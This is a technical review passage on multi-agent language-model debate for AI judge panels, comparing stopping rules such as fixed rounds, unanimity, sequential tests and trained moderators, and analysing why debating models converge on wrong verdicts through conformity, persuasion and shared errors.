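The simplest rule is to run a fixed number of rounds and return the majority verdict from the last one. Researchers often choose the number with a small pilot. In the pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), groups of three agents debated 50 graduate-level science questions. Accuracy and the share of unanimous answers both levelled off by the fourth round, so the main experiments used four rounds.

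A fixed limit on rounds suits the average question but fits easier and harder ones badly. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang et al., 2025) reports debates between GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. The models converged after an average of 2.0 rounds on GSM8K, 2.3 on MMLU and 4.1 on AIME, a math competition. Running four rounds on every question would about double the number of rounds for the easy questions and still stop many of the hard ones before the models converged.

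Even so, a short fixed limit is hard to beat. In *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran debates among eight copies of GPT-4o-mini. In each round, every copy read the latest answers of two others chosen at random. They compared running all 14 rounds with stopping at round three and with two adaptive stopping rules. They count the independent first answers as round one, so round three is the second round of debate.

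| Stopping rule | Average accuracy on five benchmarks | Thousand tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| None (14 rounds) | 76.9% | 57.4 |
| Third round | 77.3% | 12.4 |
| Stable majority | 76.1% | 13.8 |
| Stable majority and low uncertainty | 77.2% | 18.6 |

The accuracy differences are small, so the main result is that the cutoff used about a fifth of the tokens with no clear loss of accuracy. The adaptive rules had little chance of using fewer tokens, because both require two stable rounds in a row and so also can't stop before the third round.

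The last rule in the table also requires a score $U$ to stay below 1/3:

$$U = \frac{H}{2\ln n} + \frac{c}{2n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges, $c$ is how many changed their answer since the previous round, and $H$ is the entropy of the answers, which is zero when all judges agree and grows as their answers spread out. The test is weak for a panel that chooses between two verdicts. Eight judges split four to four have an entropy of ln 2, which makes the first term only 1/6. A deadlocked panel in which nobody changes their answer therefore passes the test if the program breaks the tie the same way each time.

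GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest model in the comparison, was more accurate at the third round than at the fourteenth on all three benchmarks tested, by 0.7 to 4 points. The clearest exception to this pattern was GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, which rose from 91.3% at the third round to 96.0% at the end.

### Unanimity

The reference protocol stops once all the judges' latest verdicts match. This rule needs no labels or extra model calls, and it lets the number of rounds vary by case. It still needs a cap on rounds because some panels never agree.

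Stopping at consensus ends a debate whether the agreed verdict is right or wrong. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B debated multiple-choice exam questions. In 23.9% of the cases where the models initially disagreed, all three ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. Stopping at consensus led to error rates of up to 32.1%, depending on the subject.

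Unanimity also depends heavily on which answer most agents held at the start. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared debate in groups of three agents with the same agents revising their answers alone. When the initial majority was wrong, debate ended unanimously on that wrong answer 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama. Without communication, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

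When the first answers split two to one, the debating groups reached unanimity more than twice as often as the agents working alone. They settled on the initial majority's answer 76% of the time with Qwen, 73% with Llama and 83% with Gemma. If each agent copied a random member of the group, the initial majority would win 67% of the time, so these debates seem to have amplified the initial majority's opinion somewhat. In most of these cases, a vote on the first answers would have given the same answer without waiting for unanimity.

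Waiting can also destroy useful information. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), which averaged results over five benchmarks, at least one agent started ordinary debate with the right answer in 83.0% of cases, and a majority vote on the first answers was right in 75.7%. Accuracy after debate was 77.9%, so debate recovered 2.3 of the 7.4 percentage points available. Recovery fell sharply after the first few rounds because most minority answers had disappeared by then.

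A program can at least save the judges' first verdicts, which takes almost no extra work. A unanimity check alone can't distinguish a panel that agreed from the start from one that began split and then converged, although the second panel's initial split showed some doubt about the verdict.

### Waiting for the majority to settle

Waiting for all the judges to agree can take many rounds, but stopping at the first majority can return a wrong answer. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents answer 17, 17 and 13, and the right answer is 13. After reading one another's reasoning, they answer 13, 17 and 13. Stopping at the first majority would have returned 17.

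One stopping rule requires the majority to hold for a set number of rounds, called a stability horizon. The system also checks answers as they arrive and cancels the remaining calls once enough agents agree. This matters when a panel mixes fast and slow models, since the slowest took 11 to 64 times as long as the fastest. Compared with other methods, the system cut average waiting time by a factor of 1.2 to 20 while keeping accuracy within 2.5%.

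The benefit of a stability horizon depends on how often the models change their answers. In a test by Ruan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer on 64 of 100 MMLU questions after reading the other agents' answers, while DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on one. For models that change their answers as rarely as DeepSeek-R1, an extra round mostly confirms the existing majority.

Ruan and colleagues also guarantee that later outputs are never worse than earlier ones. This assumes that an agent who reads several solutions can produce one as good as the best of them. AI judges violate that assumption when they drop a right verdict after reading a persuasive wrong argument, and they do this often enough that a panel can't rely on the guarantee.

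On a small panel, two judges who revise in parallel can persuade each other at the same time, swap verdicts and still disagree. *HCP-MAD* (2026), a system that begins with a debate between two different models, checks for this pattern. If the pair keeps exchanging answers, the system ends their debate and passes the question to a stage that uses more compute. This check seems useful for a panel choosing between two verdicts, because a swap leaves the vote count unchanged and a rule based only on the count would treat the panel as stable.

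### A stability test across many cases

Hu and colleagues stop the debate when the judges' accuracy has stopped changing across a whole set of cases. Their test works as follows.

1. After round $t$, the program counts how many of the $k$ judges are right on each case.
2. It fits a curve to the distribution of these counts.
3. It measures the distance between this round's curve and the one from the round before.
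4. If the distance is below 0.05 twice in a row, the debate ends for every case.

The curve is a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions:

$$S^t \sim w\,\mathrm{BB}(k,\alpha_1,\beta_1) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{BB}(k,\alpha_2,\beta_2)$$

$S^t$ is the number of judges who are right on a case. Under a Beta-Binomial distribution, each case has its own probability $\psi$, drawn from a Beta distribution between 0 and 1, and each of the $k$ judges is right with that probability. The model splits cases into two groups. The weight $w$ is the share of cases in the first group, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the shape of each group's Beta distribution.

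Two groups are necessary because debate tends to leave panels either all right or all wrong. Suppose 60% of cases belong to a group with $\alpha = 9$ and $\beta = 1$, where a judge is right 90% of the time on average, and the rest belong to a group with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 9$. The mixture predicts that all seven judges are right on about 34% of cases and all wrong on about 23%. A single Binomial distribution, which gives judges the same chance of being right on every case, couldn't produce peaks at both ends.

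The distance is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves:

$$D_t = \max_{\psi}\,\bigl|F^t(\psi) - F^{t-1}(\psi)\bigr|$$

$F^t(\psi)$ is the share of cases in round $t$ on which, according to the fitted curve, a judge's chance of being right is at most $\psi$. If 42% of cases had a chance of at most one half in the previous round and 38% do now, the gap at that point is 0.04. The distance between the two rounds is the largest gap anywhere on the curve. The debate stops only after two distances in a row below 0.05, so that a temporary lull doesn't end it early. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on JudgeAnything, a benchmark of judgments about images and text, the distance fell below 0.05 by the third round and then rose again before it settled.

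Across six benchmarks, the test stopped the debates after 2 to 8 rounds, and accuracy was 0 to 1.03 points lower than with a maximum of ten rounds. The threshold had only a moderate effect. For Gemini on JudgeBench, a threshold of 0.20 ended the debate after four rounds and 0.05 ended it after six, while 0.01 did not end it within the ten-round limit.

The first problem with this rule is that counting the judges who are right requires the correct verdicts, and someone who has labels for every case doesn't need a panel. The rule is usable in practice only if the panel sets the number of rounds on a labeled sample and then applies that number to new cases of the same kind. A label-free version could count the judges who chose the first response, but Hu and colleagues describe only the version with labels.

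The test also chooses one number of rounds for the whole dataset, so easy and deadlocked cases stop together. Because it compares distributions, it misses changes that cancel out. If ten panels move from all wrong to all right while ten others move the opposite way, 20 verdicts reverse but the distribution stays the same, so the test detects no change.

The most direct test of adaptive stopping is Hu and colleagues' comparison with a fixed limit of three rounds, using Gemini. Adaptive stopping took 4 to 8 rounds and was 0.03 to 0.61 points more accurate, but the standard errors were around 2 to 6 points, so the gain is too small to distinguish from noise. The paper describes adaptive stopping as using fewer rounds, which is true only relative to the ten-round maximum. With seven judges, each added round requires seven more calls.

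### Wald's sequential test

A program that runs a statistical test after every round is more likely to raise a false alarm than one that tests only once. Ten tests on independent data, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this general point about monitoring AI agents. The statistician Abraham Wald solved the problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test, which allows a check after every observation.

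Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applied Wald's test to debate. After each round, a separate model call reads the agents' latest positions and gives a consensus score $s$ between 0 and 1. Two Beta curves, fitted beforehand, describe how these scores usually look. $f_1$ applies to debates that have converged and $f_0$ to debates that have not. The program adds up how much each score favors one curve over the other:

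$$\Lambda_R = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \ln\frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}$$

If both error rates are set at 5%, the thresholds are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and −2.94. The program stops and reports a consensus at or above 2.94, or reports that no consensus is coming at or below −2.94. Between the thresholds, it runs another round, up to a cap of eight.

#### Why the threshold works

If the scores really come from $f_0$, the running ratio $e^{\Lambda}$ is a martingale, like the beliefs in the counting model. It starts at 1 and behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever holding 19 dollars. The threshold of 2.94 is ln 19, so the chance of wrongly reporting a consensus is at most 1/19, or 5.3%, however many times the program checks.

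For example, Morandi uses simulated curves with an average score of 0.67 for converged debates and 0.37 for the others:

$$f_1 = \mathrm{Beta}(6,3), \qquad f_0 = \mathrm{Beta}(3.5,6)$$

A first-round score of 0.85 gives a log-likelihood ratio of +4.71, so the program stops immediately and reports a consensus. A score of 0.20 gives −3.93, so it also stops immediately but reports no consensus. A score of 0.60 gives only +0.89, so the debate continues.

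Wald's test combines scores from successive rounds the way the Bayesian rule combines scores from different judges, by adding their log-likelihood ratios. Starting from even odds, a total of 2.94 means odds of 19 to 1, or a probability of 95%. For both rules, adding the ratios is valid only if each score is new evidence. If a debate doesn't change and the scorer gives it 0.60 in four rounds, the total reaches 3.58 and the program reports a consensus, although the last three scores only repeated the first.

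Morandi simulated this problem with correlated scores. With no correlation between rounds, the two error rates were 1.5% and 1.7%. With a correlation of 0.6, they rose to 6.5% and 7.2%, above the 5% target. The correlation may be even higher in panels whose verdicts barely change after the second round.

#### The test with real models

The debating agents were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 also gave the consensus scores. Morandi ran 200 questions from each of two benchmarks and fitted the curves on 40 others. In this experiment, $f_1$ came from debates that ended with the right answer and $f_0$ from debates that ended with a wrong one, so the test was now for correctness.

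| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Vote of three | 99.0% | 3 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0% | 4.1 |
| MMLU | Vote of three | 94.4% | 3 |
| MMLU | Five rounds | 93.8% | 15 |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2% | 32.0 |

On GSM8K, the test ended after 1.01 rounds on average. The first round is the agents' independent answers, so in nearly every case no debate took place. The program collected three answers and made one more call to check them. This saved most of the compute that five rounds would use, but the plain vote saved more and was at least as accurate. The two-point gap in accuracy is about four questions, which could easily be chance.

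On MMLU, 99.5% of the questions ran to the cap of eight rounds. The scorer gave nearly the same scores to right and wrong agreement, with fitted curves that had means of 0.93 and 0.95 respectively. Under those curves, a score of 0.95 moves the total by only about −0.3, so a debate that received it every round would need around ten rounds to reach a threshold. Morandi interprets the result as the test working correctly on input that carries no information, and recommends fitting the curves first as a warning. That advice is sound, since nearly equal curves show in advance that the test won't stop early. But in the experiment, the program made twice as many calls as five fixed rounds would have, even though the warning was available.

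The curves for wrong debates are also based on very little data. If the 40 calibration questions were as easy as the test questions, only two or three MMLU debates and probably no more than one GSM8K debate would have ended with a wrong answer. A larger sample could change either result.

Morandi only simulated debates on JudgeBench, the benchmark closest to an AI judge's work. The test stopped after about 2.5 rounds in the simulation, but Morandi had chosen the curves so that the number of rounds would match a planned target. A panel choosing between two responses is more like MMLU than GSM8K, since the judges pick from a fixed list and can agree on a wrong option as easily as on a right one. I therefore expect the scorer to have the same trouble on JudgeBench as on MMLU.

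#### Stopping when one verdict is far ahead

A confidence-weighted panel could decide when to stop without a separate scorer, by testing its combined confidence. *SMADE-IE* (2026), in which agents debate how to label information extracted from text, stops the debate when the leading label is very likely to be better than the runner-up, or when the labels' probabilities have almost stopped changing between rounds. The second rule ends debates where two labels are so similar that neither will ever pull ahead.

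The first condition is dangerous if the judges count evidence twice, because their combined belief can then pass almost any threshold even if they learn nothing new. A program using this rule would need to calculate the combined belief from the round-0 reports and update it only on new arguments.

A modern generalization of Wald's method allows checks at any time with far fewer assumptions about the data. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, it doesn't yet help with debate between language models, because testing whether the current consensus is right requires a model of how right and wrong panels vote, including how each round depends on the ones before. The paper calls building such a test an open problem.

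### A trained moderator

Researchers can train a model to decide when to stop, instead of choosing a statistic and a threshold. *Meta-Moderator* (Hu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) adds a trained moderator to a debate between two copies of a small model. After each round, the moderator reads the question and the latest responses. It then either starts another round or stops the debate and writes the final answer, which may differ from what either copy said. The debate can last at most five rounds.

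The researchers trained the moderator with reinforcement learning on debates about 500 questions each from GSM8K and MMLU. Its reward has three parts:

- up to one point for using the required output format
- one point for stopping when at least one copy has the right answer, or for continuing when neither does
- one point for a right final answer

With Llama-3.1-8B, the trained moderator scored 83.8% on GSM8K and 67.2% on MMLU, compared with 81.8% and 64.0% for stopping at consensus. It also did better than consensus stopping on three benchmarks it had not trained on. With two copies of the model, every disagreement is a tie, so the comparison with a majority vote is less informative. With three copies, the moderator beat the vote on all five benchmarks, by 3 to 12 points.

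Better stopping alone explains little of this gain. When the moderator chose the stopping round but a vote settled the answer, accuracy was between 1.1 points lower and 1.6 points higher than with an ordinary vote. Letting the moderator write the answer after a fixed three rounds also did worse than the full method on every benchmark. The two skills seem to work together, perhaps because the moderator learned to stop when it could identify the right answer.

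The error counts support that reading. Before training, the moderator gave a wrong final answer on 77 of the 385 MMLU questions where a copy had produced the right one. After training, it did so on 15 of 351. The copies produced the right answer on fewer questions after training, probably because the debates were shorter.

Such a moderator is effectively another judge, one that has special training and makes the final decision. The accuracy comparison doesn't include the trained moderator answering the questions alone, so some of its advantage may come from having learned to solve them. A single Llama without the special training, reasoning step by step, got 83.4% on GSM8K, only 0.4 points below the whole system. On the other four benchmarks, the system led that single model by 2 to 11 points.

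The reward would also need to change for a panel that chooses between two responses. Whenever two judges disagree, one of them is right, so the reward favors stopping at every disagreement. It favors continuing only when both judges are wrong, and the moderator can recognize that only by judging the case correctly on its own. Like the test based on Beta-Binomial curves, the method needs labeled cases, though only for training.

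### Deciding whether to debate at all

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) proposes debating a case only if the first prediction was uncertain, which was true of 14% of cases. When models classified how arguments relate to one another, debating every case barely helped, improving 249 predictions and spoiling 236. Debate clearly helped when the model's confidence margin was below 0.6. When the margin was above 0.8, debate changed 49 predictions, and 62% of those changes were for the worse.

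That gate relies on the first model's confidence, which is often misleading. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) found in *iMAD* that Gemini 2.0 Flash often gave wrong answers high confidence scores, sometimes higher than it gave right answers. They therefore consider how the model writes as well as its confidence score.

1. One model answers the question, then argues for a plausible alternative, and gives a confidence score for each side.
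2. A program extracts 41 features from the text, such as hedging words, contrast words, readability and counts of nouns and verbs.
3. A small neural network turns the features and the confidence score into a number between 0 and 1.
4. If the number is below 0.7, three agents with assigned roles debate the question. Otherwise the first answer stands.

The researchers trained the network on two datasets and tested it on six others. The last column of the table is the total of their decision categories.

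| Benchmark | One model | Debate on every question | *iMAD* | Share that *iMAD* sent to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 76.6% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 13.5% |
| MMLU | 86.8% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 7.5% |
| GSM8K | 71.3% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 21.9% |
| OKVQA | 88.3% | 89.8% | 90.3% | 4.4% |
| VQA-v2 | 77.5% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 7.2% |
| ScienceQA | 86.0% | 89.4% | 90.8% | 10.1% |

*iMAD* was more accurate than debating every question on five of the six benchmarks, by 8.4 points on GSM8K and by 0.1 to 1.4 points on the other four. It used 57 to 70% fewer tokens. On all six benchmarks, it also beat an earlier method that starts a debate whenever the model's confidence falls below 0.8.

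Skipping a debate can protect a right answer or miss a correction. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, debate corrected 11.9% of answers and turned 6.6% from right to wrong. *iMAD* skipped debates that would have spoiled 4.9% of answers and corrected 4.8%, so skipping saved tokens but barely changed accuracy. On GSM8K, the skipped debates would have spoiled 11.3% and corrected only 2.9%, which accounts for *iMAD*'s lead there.

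The large gain on GSM8K may overstate how much debate helps. A single Gemini 2.0 Flash got only 71.3%, while the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B got 90.2% in the experiments by Hu, Wan and colleagues. Fan and colleagues limited each response to 512 tokens, which may have cut off some of the reasoning. If so, debate was partly correcting errors caused by the limit.

The training labels also don't fully match the goal. Fan and colleagues want to find wrong answers that debate can correct and skip those it can't, but the labels record only whether the first answer was right. The network can learn from these labels which answers are doubtful, but not which ones debate would correct.

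A panel of judges has a simpler signal because it already produces several first verdicts. The reference protocol could check whether these are unanimous before the first revision instead of after it. With seven judges who are each right 60% of the time, and a correlation of 0.7 between their errors, about 65% of cases would end there, after 7 calls instead of at least 14. The protocol would then miss cases in which every judge starts out wrong and debate would have corrected them. Du and colleagues saw some of these in 2023, but how often they occur in judging tasks is an open question.

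The calls saved by stopping early could go to a different judge. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) uses a small set of labeled cases to estimate how much each candidate judge would improve the panel. Its method drops redundant judges, calls some judges only for the kinds of cases where they help, and stops adding judges when the improvement falls below a threshold. If the panel consists of copies of one model, their errors overlap so much that adding a model with different weaknesses is probably more useful than another round.

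## How judges come to agree on a wrong verdict

Suppose the judges in a debate get 80 of 100 first verdicts right. Debate then corrects 30% of the 20 wrong verdicts (six) and overturns 10% of the 80 right ones (eight), leaving 78 right. Accuracy falls even though debate corrects wrong verdicts at three times the rate at which it overturns right ones, because there were four times as many right verdicts to begin with.

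Debate raises the average judge's accuracy only if the correction rate divided by the loss rate is greater than the odds that a first verdict is right. Stronger judges have less to gain from debate because they need a higher ratio. A judge that starts at 80% accuracy needs a ratio above 4, while one that starts at 96%, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached alone on JudgeBench, needs a ratio above 24. If debate spoils 1% of the stronger judge's right verdicts, it has to correct 24% of the wrong ones to break even.

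### All seven judges or none

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, these changes of verdict, or flips, left most JudgeBench panels either all right or all wrong by round 2. This happened with all four models, and panels on the other benchmarks converged similarly. Most of the change came in the first exchange. On JudgeBench, the distance between successive rounds started at 0.25 to 0.45, compared with the stopping test's threshold of 0.05.

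After up to ten rounds of debate, panels of Gemini 2.0 Flash were right on 68.1% of JudgeBench cases and panels of Gemma-3-4B on 56.7%. If nearly all panels were unanimous, about 32% of Gemini's cases and 43% of Gemma's ended in a wrong consensus. A vote on the first verdicts would have been wrong on 34% of Gemini's cases and 45% of Gemma's, so on balance debate did not add errors for these two models. It mostly removed the dissenting verdicts that would have marked a case as doubtful.

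The all-or-none pattern has several possible causes. One may be the prompt, because all seven copies in this protocol read the same text after round 0. To separate the causes, researchers have to track individual verdict flips or change what the judges read.

### Conformity

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tracked how models changed their answers when debating in groups of three, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, then debated for two rounds. The researchers repeated this with five random samples. They compared the accuracy of a majority vote before and after the debate, and the table shows the results for five of the ten groups.

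| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |

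Accuracy fell in 21 of 30 comparisons across all ten groups and three benchmarks. Many of the differences are no larger than the standard errors, which range from about 1 to 4 points. But all ten groups got worse on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. A model was more likely to abandon a right answer the fewer of the others had given it. Models that had kept a right answer through the first round were also more likely to give it up in the second. They had already read the others' reasons by then, so the second exchange probably added little evidence.

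#### When following the majority is reasonable

Some of this switching follows the Bayesian rule. If a judge is 60% sure and two colleagues with independent evidence are each 60% sure of the opposite verdict, its odds on its own verdict fall from 1.5 to 1.5/1.5² = 2/3, so it should switch.

Pure conformity also leaves the panel's accuracy unchanged. Suppose three independent judges, choosing between two verdicts, are each right 80% of the time. In 38.4% of cases, two judges are right and outvote one who is wrong. In 9.6%, two are wrong and outvote one who is right. If every outvoted judge joins the majority, the panel is right 89.6% of the time, the same as a majority vote on the first verdicts. But every two-to-one split becomes unanimous, and in 9.6% of cases the panel loses the only judge who could have corrected it.

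Following the first majority can't make a majority vote worse, so the drops in accuracy in Wynn and colleagues' table need another explanation. They must come from groups that began with a correct majority, or with three different answers, and ended up wrong. Models in those groups must have found a wrong argument convincing or changed their answers at random.

#### Promising a payoff for correct answers

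Wynn and colleagues suspected that models favor agreement with one another over correctness, perhaps because developers train them to please users. They borrowed a remedy from political science, where paying people for correct answers to factual questions reduces partisan bias. In a new prompt, they told each model that it would receive one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and that it should maximize its total.

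The payoff did not significantly reduce flips from right to wrong, however many colleagues agreed with the model, and in many settings they became more common. This doesn't rule out a preference for agreement, since the models may have ignored an imaginary payoff. But the prompt also doesn't help an outvoted model tell which answer is right, so even a model whose only goal is accuracy has a reason to defer to two colleagues.

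#### What confidence adds to the pressure

When judges share confidence scores, an outvoted judge can still prevail if it is more confident than the others. Suppose one judge is 85% sure of the right verdict and two are each 70% sure of the wrong one. Adding their log-odds gives the right verdict a 51% chance, so it narrowly wins.

That protection can disappear after one round. If the two wrong judges see that they agree and each raise their confidence to 85%, the right verdict's chance falls to 15%, even though neither has found new evidence. Pitre and colleagues saw confidence rise this way in groups that ended with a wrong answer, which is another reason to weight by round-0 confidence.

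#### Ordering a model to disagree

Liang and colleagues try to prevent conformity with a two-sided debate in which one model is told to argue against the other's answer, but this can make the answers less accurate. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested this and other kinds of debate on seven text benchmarks. Compared with one model answering alone, two-sided debate lowered average accuracy from 51.0% to 38.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 66.2% to 60.1% for GPT-4o-mini.

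Hu and colleagues tried the same method on judging tasks with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and it did worse than a single judge on four of five benchmarks. On LLMBar, it was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a single judge and 81.8% for ordinary debate. Hu and colleagues suggest that equal time gives the wrong side an equal chance to persuade the judge. A rule that forces disagreement also applies when the first answer is right, which for a good judge is most of the time.

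#### Hiding who said what

The reference protocol labels the evaluations "Judge 1", "Judge 2" and so on, so a judge can count how many other judges disagree with it. A program could instead merge the reasons for each verdict into one list, without names or vote counts.

Hiding the judges' labels might help prevent agreement on a wrong verdict. The closest evidence is a test of false news claims by Metales and colleagues, in which the outlets' separate names seemed to sway Llama 3.2 more than the repetition did. Judges' labels may have the same effect. But hiding them would also hide real confirmation, such as two judges finding the same flaw independently. An experiment would need to measure both effects in a panel.

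#### Choosing which colleagues each judge reads

A third remedy limits what an outvoted judge reads. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, built a system called DEAR that decides after each round which responses each model will see next. It works as follows with three models:

1. A program scores how similar each pair of responses is, from 0 to 1, by comparing their conclusions and their reasoning.
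2. It turns the scores into a weight for each colleague and an uncertainty. If a model's response has similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 with the other two, the program adds 3, the number of models, to their sum and divides by the total of 4.4. The weights are 0.20 and 0.11, and the uncertainty is 3/4.4 = 0.68.
3. A small neural network reads these numbers for all three models and decides, for every pair, whether one will see the other's response.
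4. A second network sets how much randomness goes into each model's next response.

The researchers trained both networks with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers, and left the language models unchanged. They measured harmful conformity, the share of correct minority answers that changed to the majority's wrong answer in the next round. The table gives this rate for copies of Qwen3-8B.

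| Who reads what | GSM8K | MATH-500 | ARC-C | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 43.3% | 51.4% | 22.5% | 41.7% |
| Only fluent responses pass | 32.7% | 70.9% | 62.5% | 31.0% |
| CortexDebate | 19.2% | 23.3% | 16.7% | 20.8% |
| DEAR | 12.5% | 18.3% | 14.2% | 18.3% |

The method in the second row passes on only the responses with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model. It raised harmful conformity on two of the four benchmarks. A plausible reason is that a common misconception is as unsurprising to the model as a fact, so the filter keeps the misconception and drops the unusual correction.

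CortexDebate, which also filters messages, lowered harmful conformity on all four benchmarks. Wu, Song and colleagues classify it as a confidence-based method, so scoring the models' reliability doesn't always increase conformity. But its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, was only 69.3%, compared with 76.3% when every model read all the others' messages. The models resisted wrong majorities more often, but the share of wrong minority answers that switched to a right majority's answer also fell, from 73.9% to 59.6%. Since Qwen was usually right on this benchmark, an outvoted copy was probably wrong more often than right, and CortexDebate lost more accuracy by blocking corrections than it gained by protecting right answers.

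DEAR reduced harmful conformity without preventing helpful conformity. On MATH-500, 82.5% of wrong minority answers switched to the right majority's answer, and accuracy rose to 85.0%. The exact rates of harmful conformity are uncertain because the measure counts only cases where a right minority faced a wrong majority. GSM8K probably had a few dozen such cases at most, since it had 400 questions and accuracy was above 90%.

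In one published example, DEAR protected a correct minority answer. A physics question gave a size estimate for a Feynman diagram, including a factor of 1/(4π)⁶, and asked how many loops the diagram had. The answer is three, because each loop contributes 1/(4π)². One copy of the model answered three, for a weak reason, and the other two answered six. In the next round, DEAR showed the first copy no other responses, and that copy worked out the correct rule by itself. A second copy, which saw both other responses, rechecked its calculation and switched to three. The last copy switched a round later.

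DEAR also worked with newer models. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, average accuracy rose from 49.3% under ordinary debate to 62.6% under DEAR on three math benchmarks, and from 61.7% to 68.3% on three sets of other questions. Some of the gain may come from the second network, which changes how the models write rather than what they read.

The system needs labeled questions for training, and it works less well on other kinds of questions. When GPT-4o-mini answered questions about common misconceptions, the system scored 76.0% with networks trained on math and 83.5% with networks trained on general questions, while ordinary debate scored 72.0%. The experiments don't include panels that choose between two responses. The similarity scores would probably be less useful to the selector there, because the judges' conclusions can differ in only one way.

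### Persuasion and majority pressure

A wrong argument can also change a judge's mind because the judge misses the flaw in it. Wu, Li and Li (2025) studied this in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* using logic puzzles, where the answer is certain and every step can be checked. Each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The models have to work out everyone's role from what the characters say.

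Three or four models each assign a role to every character. They then discuss one character at a time, and each model may revise its own assignment before the team moves on. A majority vote decides each role, and a stronger model breaks ties.

The average model's accuracy rose after debate from 35.3% to 77.1% on puzzles with four characters and from 22.7% to 44.9% on puzzles with eight. Such gains are easier for models that start out mostly wrong, as these did, because they have few right answers to lose. The study doesn't compare these teams with models that reason alone for equally long, so some of the gain may come from working through the puzzle one character at a time rather than from the debate itself.

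#### How models respond to a wrong majority

Models that began in a correct majority stayed correct more than 97% of the time, but those that began in a wrong majority usually did not recover. In these cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash ended with the correct role 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so 3.6% of the time in one of its teams.

Wu, Li and Li interpret this as majority pressure suppressing correction. That may be partly right, but these models held the wrong answer themselves, so the low rates also show how hard it is for a model to notice its own mistake when others share it. Models that began in the minority, by contrast, were more likely to keep a right answer than to correct a wrong one, which suggests that they tended to stick with their first answer more than to move toward the majority.

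Teams rarely overturned a wrong majority, but these reversals had the strongest positive link with the final score, and the link was stronger for larger puzzles. A protocol that makes models less likely to change their answers could therefore protect correct minorities and still lower accuracy, if it also keeps wrong majorities from switching.

#### Recognizing a sound argument

Wu, Li and Li also had a separate model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of the arguments from 1 to 4. Models that followed highly rated arguments, whether their own or another debater's, were right more than 90% of the time, while most of those that didn't were right less than 55% of the time. A sound argument nearly always leads to the right answer on a logic puzzle, so the setup produces some of this gap.

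Highly rated arguments did not always help the models that read them. On the eight-character puzzles, teammates ended up right 80% of the time when GPT-5 mini supplied such an argument, and 93% of the time when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini did. This is probably because GPT-4.1 mini's team included a stronger model to read its arguments, while GPT-5 mini's teammates were weaker. A judge that can't check arguments may not be able to tell a persuasive wrong one from a sound one, and adding a better arguer to the panel doesn't solve that.

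This matters more for judging text than for solving puzzles, because a model can check a proposed role in a puzzle against every character's statement, but there is often no such test for whether one essay is better than another.

#### Confidence as a form of persuasion

Wynn and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and Khanna in which one model states a true answer calmly and another argues for a false one with confidence and emotion. The model acting as judge often chose the false answer with high confidence. In a confidence-weighted debate, a judge convinced this way would report that high confidence to the rest of the panel, giving the false answer a large weight.

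Letting models see one another's confidence scores had little effect on the puzzles, though. The final share of correct roles was 2.3 points higher when they could, with a standard error of 1.7, which is compatible with no effect. The models scored their own confidence from 1 to 10, and the researchers did not correct the scores for overconfidence. The result suggests that uncorrected scores do little to help or harm a debate when the models can check the reasoning, but it is weak evidence about debates where they can't.

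### Shared mistakes

Judges that begin with the same wrong answer don't need to persuade anyone. Li and colleagues examined 100 failed debates by hand and sorted them by cause:

- In 65, the models reinforced one another's wrong assumptions.
- In 17, a right answer came up during the debate, but the final selection missed it.
- In the remaining 18, either a model that had been right conformed to a wrong consensus, or the debate degenerated into repetition and formatting errors.

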